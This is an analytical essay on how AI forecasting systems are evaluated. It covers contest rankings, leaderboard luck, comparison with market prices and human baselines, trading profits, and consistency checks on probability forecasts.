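An AI won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup in a field of hundreds. AIs also came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times. But in FutureEval that same summer, the Pro team was slightly ahead of the bot team, and the four best Pros each outscored every bot. Both results can be correct because the contests measure different things.

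Beating everyone who entered the Cup does not show that a system can beat the best human forecasters. The Cup is open to anyone, but entry is voluntary, and the best forecasters may have decided that a share of $5,000 was not worth a summer of forecasting. Metaculus, by contrast, hires its Pros to answer the FutureEval questions.

Ranking by total points also favours entrants who answer every question. Metaculus (2026) releases a new batch every week, which is a burden for someone with a job. In the spring FutureEval ranking, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-best average among the Pros and bots but came 15th on total points, because it had answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Ranking by totals is still sensible, since a high average over a few questions may be luck.

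Cup scores also depend on keeping forecasts up to date, which takes a bot little effort. FutureEval scores only the forecast that stands when a question closes. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Few people would do that every day for dozens of questions. For someone who needs current forecasts on many subjects, this advantage may matter more than accuracy at a single moment.

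The Cup also ranks entrants individually, so its result doesn't show how the winner would have done against ten Pros who could confer.

Finally, the win adds little to what the top ten already showed. De Neufville reported in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places, and if those ten entrants had been equally skilled, an AI would have won half the time. Holding five of the ten places is impressive if bots were a small minority of the entrants, but not if they were half. De Neufville compares such placings to exhibition results rather than stringent head-to-head contests, though he also thinks that AI forecasters are now close to human performance. His own company's system came third in the spring Cup and missed the top five in summer.

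### Luck and gambling on leaderboards

The top score on a leaderboard usually reflects luck as well as skill. Suppose ten systems on ForecastBench were equally accurate on market questions and each score had a standard error of 0.009, about the size that Dominus's intervals imply. If the errors were unrelated, the best of the ten would on average appear 1.5 standard errors, or nearly 0.014, better than it was. That is about three times Cassi's lead over the superforecasters. The true effect is probably smaller, because systems that answer the same questions tend to be lucky or unlucky together. But the institute chose Cassi's system because it was at the top, so its score is more likely to worsen than improve as more questions resolve.

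Entrants can also deliberately rely on luck. Suppose a contest has 50 yes-or-no questions, ten of which depend on a single 50-50 event, such as a close election. All 100 entrants give identical answers to the other 40. An honest entrant answers 50% to each of the ten linked questions and gets a Brier score of 0.25 on each. A gambler picks a winner and answers 0% or 100% to each of the ten accordingly. The gambler is equally likely to score 0 on all ten or 1 on all ten, so the expected score is 0.5 per question, twice as bad as the honest entrant's.

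The gambler nevertheless comes first half the time. A right guess makes the gambler's average over the 50 questions 0.05 better than everyone else's, and a wrong guess makes it 0.15 worse. If the winner gets $5,000, the gambler can expect to earn $2,500. The 99 honest entrants share the other half of the chances, so each can expect about $25. If two people gamble, one on each side, no honest entrant can win. The logarithmic score penalizes a wrong guess much more severely, but that doesn't matter to someone who cares only about coming first.

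More questions with separate causes would make such a gamble less likely to succeed. Sharing the prize money in proportion to points, as the Cup did for its human entrants, gives entrants much less reason to gamble. But a start-up may value the publicity of a first place more than any prize, and it loses little by finishing 200th. A single first place can't rule out a gamble, though a record over several seasons could. No one has shown that the Cup's winner gambled.

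The next large contest of this kind will have the same weaknesses. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) invites AI systems to compete with people for a $10,000 prize pool on roughly 35 questions. If the difference between two entrants' scores varies from question to question as much as it did for the two FutureEval teams in spring, its margin of error will be about six points. Single forecasters' scores usually vary more than teams' scores, so the real margin is likely to be wider.

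### Which humans?

Whether AI chatbots look level with humans at fantasy football or far behind them depends on which humans they are compared with. Players pick a team of real footballers and score points for how those footballers perform. Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) analysed teams run on the instructions of seven AI chatbots over the first eight rounds of the English season. The chatbots' teams averaged 499 points, three fewer than the average human and about 75 fewer than the top 1,000 humans. However, the top 1,000 may be a misleading standard. Over 13 million teams entered the previous season, and if Reuters chose the top 1,000 by their results in those same eight rounds, much of their lead will have been luck.

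A study of business forecasts had the same problem with its human baseline, and its sample was small. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft led from the University of Michigan, tested whether language models could predict which technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The researchers chose 30 projects that had launched after the models' training cutoffs and were still collecting pledges. They registered all predictions before the campaigns closed, which rules out most of the leaks that affect backtests.

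Humans and models read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out the money raised so far. Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons they won. They recruited 346 people with management experience through the online platform Prolific and combined their answers into one ranking in the same way. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without using any technology.

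Csaszar and colleagues measured accuracy by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order, where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing averages 0.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs of projects in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | about 52% |

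Gemini's lead over the managers is large and statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the managers were a weak baseline. Each was paid $7.50, with a small chance of a bonus, and compared only three pairs, so saw just six of the 30 projects. The combined ranking was therefore built from the judgements of people who could not compare those six with the other 24. Csaszar and colleagues liken their result to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion, but nobody had checked whether any of these managers could predict such outcomes.

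The investors were a more serious comparison, but the evidence that the models beat them is weaker. The difference between Gemini and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, although the draft says that its tests confirm the top models' superiority over the human benchmarks. The comparison also sets the best of 19 models against the best of three people, so the models had more chances to get a high score by luck. Several models from the GPT-5 family scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's result was not an isolated fluke. But Claude models that do well on most other tests ranked near the bottom of the 19, and the smallest of three Gemma models beat the largest. Either this task depends on something other than general ability, or 30 projects are too few to rank the models reliably.

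The investors' results ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, so a study with only one investor could have found experts useless or fairly good, depending on which one it recruited. Even that range may be largely due to chance. With 30 projects, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.7 for the best investor and about 0.5 to 0.87 for Gemini. On a larger set of projects, the best investor might prove barely better than guessing or almost as good as the best model.

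## Comparison with market prices

A market price partly avoids the problem of choosing which humans to compare with a system, because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it. A contract on a prediction market typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 36 cents implies a chance of about 36%. A trader with good reason to believe the chance is 50% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

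Prices also respond quickly to news. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a market on whether xAI would release its Grok 4 model by the end of 2025. On 27 June, Elon Musk announced that the model would come out just after 4 July, and the implied probability jumped to between 95 and 99%. A study reported in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) found that Kalshi, an American prediction market, had a perfect record of predicting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions.

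On some subjects, market prices are only slightly more accurate than simple methods. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2010 study in which prediction markets' errors were only 3% smaller than a simple statistical model's for sports and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. It argues that the small gain for sports is still impressive because leagues work hard to keep results unpredictable.

### Scoring well by repeating the price

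A system that can see the market price can match the price's accuracy without any forecasting ability. ForecastBench's tournament supplies the price as the freeze value. Vaticinus Research compared 130 entries from the tournament's first round in July 2024. Each entry was a language model with a particular prompt and set of information. Of the 15 entries with the best Brier scores on market questions, 14 had the price in their prompts. The winner scored 0.100 and the price alone scored 0.069, so the winner would have done better by repeating the price.

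Good Judgment cites a later case that the Forecasting Research Institute had itself reported, in which GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that forecasts and prices lay on a straight line. Good Judgment complains that the institute did not discuss the subject again in its parity announcement.

Anyone who wants the best available probability should look at the market price. But the price is usually free, so a system that only repeats it is not worth paying for, and its score is weak evidence of how it would do on questions that no market covers.

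### What a forecast adds to the price

A better test is whether the forecast and the price together are more accurate than the price alone. The simplest version takes a weighted average:

combined forecast = w × forecast + (1 − w) × price.

The tester combines the forecast and the market price in a weighted average, and finds the forecast weight between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest Brier score on resolved questions. This is a regression of the outcomes on the forecast and the price, with the two weights constrained to add up to 1. If the best forecast weight is zero, the forecast adds nothing to the price. If it is reliably above zero, the forecast contains information that the price lacks, even if the forecast alone is less accurate.

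In this invented example, event A happened and event B did not.

| | Event A | Event B | Brier score | Brier score when averaged equally with the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 50% | 10% | 0.130 | – |
| System X | 80% | 50% | 0.145 | 0.106 |
| System Y | 50% | 15% | 0.136 | 0.133 |

Y would rank above X on a leaderboard, but Y's forecasts are just the market price with a small error, and combining them with the price gives a less accurate forecast than the price alone. X does badly on event B, where the price was nearly right, and well on event A, where the price was uninformative. When combining a forecaster with the price, the best weight is 44% for X and zero for Y.

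With real data, a useless forecast will often seem to help a little, because the best weight always fits the questions used to choose it at least as well as a weight of zero does. The tester has to choose the weight on some questions and score it on others, or subtract the improvement expected from a useless forecast.

Vaticinus Research fits one regression that predicts outcomes from the market price and another that also uses the forecast, then measures how much the second improves the average logarithmic score. Even a useless forecast has an expected improvement of 1/(2N), where N is the number of questions, or 0.01 with 50 questions, so the paper subtracts this amount. After this correction, the benchmark's standard set of models added only about 0.001 over 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, and newer models added no more than older ones. The superforecasters added about 0.09 in their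 single round. An improvement of 0.09 is equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60% to about 66%, and one of 0.001 to raising it from 60% to 60.1%.

The result for the models is more certain than the size of the human advantage. On the 56 questions that both groups answered in 2024, the superforecasters added 0.087 more than the models, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.004 to 0.177. Some of the superforecasters' gain may also come from correcting known biases in prices, such as traders' tendency to overpay for long shots. The standard models also do not represent the best harnesses of 2026. Outside teams' systems added 0.004 on average, but almost zero when their best round is excluded.

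This measure is too noisy to rank individual systems. Rankings from random halves of the questions had an average correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.87 for rankings based on Brier scores.

### The copier line

Dominus published an analysis in August 2026, with public code, that expresses the problem in the leaderboard's own units. It calculates the Brier Index that an entrant would get on ForecastBench's market questions by submitting the price in the prompt unchanged. The adjusted score uses the market price on the day forecasts are due. The price in the prompt is ten days older, which makes its Brier score worse by 0.0076. Adding this to the index's constant gives the copier's score:

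100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93.

Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than this score. The superforecasters were 4.67 points above it, and Cassi's system was 5.67 points above it.

ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% to everything, and 68.1 with it. Scores improved in 29 of 30 runs, but 68.1 is still below the 70.93 the models would have scored by copying the price exactly, so on balance their adjustments made it less accurate. Vaticinus Research found much the same in 46 matched pairs from July 2024. The price improved the Brier scores of all 17 underlying models, but what the models added to the price stayed close to zero.

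Dominus also compared 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, with the market price. To estimate the role of luck, it redrew each entry's questions at random 2,000 times and recalculated the entry's average score each time. After correction for multiple tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

About 90 entries scored close enough to the market price that they might have been equally accurate. If they all were, about two would still appear significantly better than the price by luck. The two that did were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast.

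Dominus argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters deserve a separate test because other people had singled them out beforehand. That test gives p-values of 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. The argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out for its high rank, so its p-value understates the chance that it was lucky.

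No entry beat the market price after correction, but this doesn't prove that none can. The correction is severe when few entries do well. A p-value of 0.004 would have survived it only if at least 43 entries had p-values that low.

The 442 entries were judged against the due-date price, although Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were shown, which was ten days older. An entrant who copied the price in the prompt would usually do slightly worse than the due-date price, and so could be among the 442. The count of 204 out of 273 uses the price in the prompt but doesn't account for luck. Despite these limits, both figures indicate that most entries fail to improve on the price.

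Forecasting close to the market price doesn't prove that a system copied it. One anonymous entry among the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. But half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where any well-informed forecaster will come close to the price. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so nobody else can tell whether a system used the supplied price, looked up a newer one or reached a similar number independently. Testing the same system with prices hidden would help distinguish these possibilities.

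The superforecasters also saw the market price on all 90 of their market questions. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their lead over the price therefore shows how well they could improve on it, not how well they would have forecast without it.

### The AIA Forecaster

The AIA Forecaster, built by a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, offers better evidence that an AI system can add information to a market price. Ten agents search the news and make independent forecasts. A supervisor model identifies where they disagree and searches for facts that might resolve the disagreement. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, so a formula then moves the result further away, turning 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%.

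The system's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters across all 498 questions in ForecastBench's first round. Of these, 76 were market questions, so forecasts on them can also be compared with the market price.

| Forecaster | Brier score on 76 market questions |
|---|---|
| Language model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Language model with the price, no search | 0.103 |
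| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| AIA Forecaster without the price | 0.085 |
| AIA Forecaster with the price | 0.075 |
| Superforecasters | 0.074 |

The AIA Forecaster did better than the market price without seeing it. But the sample of 76 questions was so small that even the superforecasters' lead over the price had a p-value of 0.07.

Alur and colleagues then built a harder test from a popular prediction market. They took 322 contracts on politics, economics and technology that resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025, leaving out any that had been open for less than a week or had fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. They asked about each one as of five dates, which made 1,610 questions. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1258, worse than the market's 0.1106 (lower is better).

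Combining the system's forecast with the market price still seemed to improve accuracy. The best combination gave 67% of the weight to the price and 33% to the system, so a price of 60% and a forecast of 90% would become a combined forecast of 70%. It scored 0.106, about 4% better than the price alone. Alur and colleagues left out each question in turn when choosing the weights and scored the combination on that question, which avoids most of the illusory gain from fitting and scoring the weights on the same questions.

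The 95% interval for the system's weight runs from 12% to 47%. It is probably too narrow if the calculation treated the five questions about each contract as independent, since all five have the same outcome.

A more serious concern is that this was a backtest. The market price on the chosen date did not include the outcome, so a few leaked outcomes could produce a gain of 4%. One model in the same test, OpenAI's OSS-120b, scored 0.1076 and seemed to beat the market, but Alur and colleagues rejected the result after finding that 17% of its searches had returned information from after that date. They found that leaks had little effect on the AIA Forecaster itself, but they checked this on the ForecastBench questions rather than the harder set.

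The researchers also ran a live test in August 2025, which ruled out leaks. On 64 contracts that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 without seeing prices and the market scored 0.111, but 64 contracts are too few to show which was better. For 1,750 contracts that were still open, the researchers measured how far the forecasts were from the market price. Copying the price would have earned a perfect score, so this measure can't show whether the system added anything.

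The backtest on 1,610 questions therefore remains the main evidence that the system adds information to a heavily traded market. The result is promising, but the gain is small enough that the combined forecast needs a live test.

### Interest-rate decisions

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, this was a backtest on decisions from November 2024 onward, with controls against leakage. The AI system did about as well as the market. Its explanation for the April 2026 meeting stated that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and a week before the September 2025 meeting it had listed two such trackers as its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

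Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on Federal Reserve rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. The Federal Reserve cut rates. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better than the market's by 0.0064. If there had been no cut, their score would have been worse by 0.15, which would cancel the gain from 24 such successes. A forecaster who gives a 100% chance therefore needs a long record before anyone can tell good judgement from overconfidence.

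Such a record takes years to build because the Federal Reserve normally holds only eight scheduled meetings a year. A test from November 2024 to June 2026 covers about 14 of them, and Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* reaches 25 meetings only by including three other central banks. Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times analysis in which superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. That calculation is more credible because it comes from the newspaper rather than from a company that sells superforecasts. But when both sets of forecasts are already close to the correct outcome, a 30% smaller error can be a very small difference in probability.

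Kalshi's "perfect" record doesn't contradict these results. If "perfect" means that the highest-priced outcome happened every time, a forecaster could still beat Kalshi by giving that outcome a higher probability.

Good Judgment also argues that an AI anchored to market trackers cannot avoid following a market that overreacts. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices shifted sharply to imply an end to rate rises and superforecasters rightly changed their forecasts very little. The example shows how people can add information to a market price, but Good Judgment chose it. The limitation also isn't inherent in AI, because a developer can hide market prices from a system, as Alur and colleagues did in their live test.

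### Trading profits

Betting against a market seems to test directly whether a forecaster has information not already in the price, since a trader without any should not expect to profit. Hindustan Times reports that one of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the market's history. Hürriyet Daily News identifies him as Theo Summer, a co-founder, and says he "used AI tools", which leaves unclear how much of his profit came from the AI and how much from his own decisions. Hindustan Times also reports that FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio, which bets where the company's AI disagrees with the price, had grown by 6% since June from an initial $100,000.

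The $1.94 million is about 55,000 times the original stake. If prices were exactly right and trading were free, no betting strategy could have more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of such a gain. But if a million people had each tried the boldest possible strategy, about 18 would have succeeded by luck. Prediction markets have millions of users, and reporters write about the winners. Most users don't gamble so boldly, and a professional developer of forecasting systems is more likely than most to have an edge, so skill is a plausible explanation, but the profit alone can't establish it.

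Returns also depend heavily on bet size. For example, a trader might start with $35 and stake the same share of the current balance on each of 540 contracts. The contracts are priced at 50 cents for events that happen 60% of the time, and the trader wins exactly 60% of the bets.

| Share staked on each bet | Final balance |
|---|---|
| 2% | about $270 |
| 20% | about $1.85 million |
| 50% | practically nothing |

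The forecasts are equally good in all three cases, so the final balance depends as much on how someone bets as on how well they forecast. Large bets also push the price against the buyer, so a trader with a small account can exploit errors that would be worth little to a large fund. This makes a percentage return on $35 hard to compare with one on $100,000.

FutureSearch's 6% gain is smaller, and how strongly it suggests skill depends on how many separate bets produced it. A trader with no skill who made 100 unrelated even-money bets of $1,000 would have about a 31% chance of gaining at least 6%, compared with about 3% for 1,000 such bets of $100. Fees could also matter, since a fee of one cent on a 50-cent contract is 2% of the stake. A trader who bought $300,000 of these contracts over the summer would pay $6,000 in fees, as much as FutureSearch's whole gain.

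Some traders profit mainly from speed. Someone who bought Grok 4 contracts moments after Musk's announcement could have made money by reading the news before other traders. Speed is an advantage for an AI system, but it is a different ability from judging the same information better.

An audited record would resolve many of these questions. It would have to include every account the company or trader used, even the losing ones, with all deposits, fees and open positions. For each trade, it would have to show the time, the size and the system's forecast beforehand. An auditor could then check whether the forecasts were more accurate than the market prices, separately from any human choices about what to buy and how much to stake. Neither newspaper gives the number of trades, their sizes or the fees.

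Even an audited trading profit would not contradict the poor results on ForecastBench. The benchmark scores a system on every question and favours questions from heavily traded markets, while a trader can bet only in the few markets where the price looks wrong. A profitable system may therefore add no information to most market prices.

Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other co-founder, told Hürriyet Daily News that prediction markets "will soon just be dominated by AI forecasting systems". His company sells such systems, so the claim is partly a sales pitch. If he is right, market prices will become less useful as a human baseline because they will increasingly reflect AI forecasts. A system's forecast could then appear to add no information beyond the price because the system's own trades had already moved it.

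## Consistency checks that need no known answer

A consistency check compares a system's answers only with one another, so it needs no outcomes, human forecasts or market prices. A tester can run it on the day of the forecast, even on questions about 2035 or problems that no human can solve.

### A rule for answers nobody knows

Fluri and colleagues reduce the idea to one condition:

if P(x₁, x₂, …), then Q(y₁, y₂, …).

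Here x₁ and x₂ are inputs, such as two questions, and y₁ and y₂ are their true answers, which the tester doesn't need to know. P is a relation between the inputs that a person can verify, and Q is a relation that must then hold between the true answers. The tester gives the system both inputs and checks whether Q holds for its answers.

Suppose we ask a system how likely a government is to fall this year, and then how likely it is to survive the year. The two outcomes are opposites, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. If the system answers 70% and 45%, it has made at least one error, whatever happens to the government.

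One violation of a consistency rule proves an error, but to prove that a system is always consistent, a tester would have to try every possible set of related inputs. The tester must also be right that the rule applies. If two questions look like paraphrases but have different resolution criteria, different answers may both be correct.

### Deriving the checks for probabilities

The rules follow from counting possible futures. If there are 100 equally likely futures and an event happens in 60 of them, it doesn't happen in the other 40, so the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Every future in which something happens by 2030 is also one in which it happens by 2035, so it can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2035.

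A happens in every future where A and B both happen, so "A and B" can't be likelier than A alone. Its probability also has a lower limit. If A happens in 80 of 100 equally likely futures and B in 70, then A is missing from 20 and B from 30. At most 50 futures lack at least one of them, so both happen in at least 50.

The probability of B given A is the share of A's futures in which B also happens. If A happens in 40 futures, and B happens in half of those, both happen in 20:

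P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Starting from B instead gives P(B) × P(A | B). The two products must be equal, which is Bayes' rule. The law of total probability comes from splitting the futures into two groups. If a recession has a 30% chance, and the government has an 80% chance of losing an election in a recession and a 40% chance otherwise, its overall chance of losing must be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 52%.

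### Chess positions with the same value

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that is certainly superhuman. It rates a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). The rules of chess guarantee that some positions have equal value, whatever that value is. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value if there are no pawns and nobody can castle. Swapping the two sides' positions doesn't change the value for the player to move. If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same to that player before and after it. The value should also barely change after the move the program considers best.

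The table shows how often Leela's two ratings differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

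The rotation figures are the highest partly because the researchers transformed each board seven times and counted the largest difference. Severe failures were rare. In one game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a move that allowed White to force checkmate. After that move, Leela put Black's chances at 0%.

Random sampling can miss such failures. When the researchers used a search algorithm to evolve positions on which Leela's evaluations were inconsistent, they found up to nine times as many severe failures as with random sampling. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later replication by Martin and colleagues confirmed that another engine, Stockfish, was inconsistent when it searched only ten half-moves ahead, but found it much more consistent when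 it searched deeper.

Hu and colleagues ran similar checks on six general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rotated 500 positions without pawns by 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model rated the original and rotated positions within three pawns' worth of each other in no more than 10.6% of pairs, and the models often declared the rotated positions illegal. Leela, by contrast, rarely contradicts itself on such boards. The check therefore clearly distinguishes a strong evaluator from a weak one, but it is less clear whether it can distinguish between two strong ones.

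### Legal judgments

Legal decisions are hard to check because experts disagree, and because nobody can observe whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended if released. Fluri and colleagues trained a small language model to predict whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. They reworded one fact in each of 500 cases without changing its meaning. Rewording a random fact changed the prediction only when the model's original probability of a violation was close to 50%. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of no violation, but only 7% of its predictions of a violation.

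They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, then asked again after altering each suspect's criminal record in ten ways. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. The test relies on the rule that an extra crime should not help a suspect. This is a legal principle rather than a law of logic, but few people would dispute it.

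### The forecasting tests of 2023

For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues wrote or collected 380 questions and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 variants of them. They scored each consistency violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

| Check | Size of the violation | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and opposite | Distance of the sum from 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
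| Paraphrases | Widest gap between two wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Order over time | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation with the expected order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Square root of the gap between the two products | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The questions about order over time were about quantities that can only rise or only fall. For example, the number of people who have climbed Everest by 2040 can't be lower than the number by 2036, and the men's 100-metre world record can't get slower.

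GPT-4 was more consistent than its predecessor on every check, but the failure rates can't be compared between checks because each check scores errors differently. A score above 0.2 counts as a strong failure. On the negation check, this means the two probabilities miss 100% by more than 20 points. On Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap between two products that should be equal, so a gap of just over 4 points is enough. On order over time, swapping two neighbouring forecasts out of five scores only 0.05. GPT-4's strong failure rate of 58.8% on Bayes' rule is therefore weak evidence that conditional questions were especially hard for it.

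Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some of these contradictions could have been due to chance. The researchers asked the models each question four times with the same wording and found that chance explained less than 20% of the strong violations in the paraphrase test.

### Measuring inconsistency as a betting loss

A trader can make a riskless profit, called arbitrage, from a forecaster whose probabilities contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance. The forecaster will buy or sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens for 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't for 50 cents. A trader sells the forecaster one of each and collects $1.10. Exactly one contract pays out, so the trader pays $1.00 and keeps 10 cents. If the prices added up to 90 cents, the trader would buy both contracts and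 again make 10 cents.

The same method also works for dates. If the forecaster gives 40% to an event by 2030 and 30% by 2035, the trader sells the first contract and buys the second, gaining 10 cents. If the event happens by 2030, the two payouts cancel. If it happens between 2031 and 2035, the trader also collects a dollar.

Against fixed prices the trader could repeat this without limit, so the profit would not show how bad the contradiction was. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore imagine a market whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves an event's price from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if the event happens, and the corresponding amount for "No" if it doesn't. The violation is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. If the forecaster gives a to an event and b to its opposite, this is

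−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For forecasts of 60% and 50%, the trader does best by moving the prices to about 55% and 45%, and earns 0.01 whichever outcome occurs. The researchers made 0.01 the threshold for failing a check. The formula gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to a total ten points away from 100%, but they earn the trader 0.057, more than five times as much. The extra weight is reasonable because a forecast of 1% where 11% was right understates the risk by a factor of eleven.

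### Does consistency track accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All of the questions had resolved in mid-2024. A language model turned them into sets of related questions for ten consistency checks. It combined two topics only if it rated them as relevant to each other, which excluded questions such as what SpaceX would be worth if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grew. A further step removed sets with faulty logic. The forecasters, built on eight language models, answered each question separately.

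The more consistent forecasters tended to have better (lower) Brier scores. The correlation between total violations and Brier score was 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. A second measure of inconsistency, based on standard deviations instead of profits, gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated less strongly with the same Brier scores than either measure of inconsistency did, at 0.55 and 0.38.

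The individual checks varied widely in how strongly they correlated with accuracy. On the platform questions, violations of the rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores. The correlation for the negation check was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where the forecasters that failed it more were, if anything, slightly more accurate. With few forecasters and ten checks, some of the highest correlations will be due to luck.

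The comparison also mixed strong and weak models. Strong models are better at most things, including logic and forecasting, so the correlation doesn't establish that the more consistent of two equally capable systems is more accurate. A tester would need evidence from equally capable systems to apply the result to the leading systems of 2026, which are close together on the leaderboards.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes three of their checks. By the conditions they list, it passes seven of the ten. Its answers to an event and its opposite add up to 100%, its answers to paraphrases match, and it never rates "A and B" as likelier than A. It fails only the three checks that involve multiplying conditional probabilities or adding the chances of separate events. On the news questions, those three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy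 by the betting measure, perhaps because a forecaster can't pass them just by keeping its answers near 50%.

### Newer models

In late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini still failed the negation check on more than half of the question sets that Paleka and colleagues gave it. Newer models do better on some checks than on others. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that, on its English questions, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. But when a quantity in the question increased and the probability should have steadily risen or steadily fallen, all five models moved it the wrong way 28 to 33% of the time.

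*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on checks of mutually exclusive outcomes and of outcomes that imply one another. Its checks compare forecasts for the outcomes of a single event, which are easier to keep consistent if a model is given all the outcomes at once.

A forecaster that answers each question separately does much worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), from the laboratory that built the AIA Forecaster, gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and tested it on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. For each question, another model wrote the opposite question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of ever broader events. When the researchers added the probabilities of an event and its opposite, the average squared error was 0.047. The square root is 0.22, so the sum typically missed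 100% by something like 22 points, though large misses count disproportionately in such an average. Faulty questions are unlikely to explain much of this, since the researchers inspected 50 question sets of each kind and found no mistakes.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each has been right before. One newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being a careful source. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is 30.7%. The model must work out each of these four numbers in a separate conversation. The test then compares its direct answer for the overall chance with the value implied by its other three answers.

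The direct and implied answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. On the log-odds scale that Potash mainly uses, the gaps were two to five times as large for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5. He also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting contradictions. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, and their gaps varied about equally with the wording. Averaging several answers would reduce GLM's gaps, which varied around zero, but would leave part of each of Gemini's, which varied around other values.

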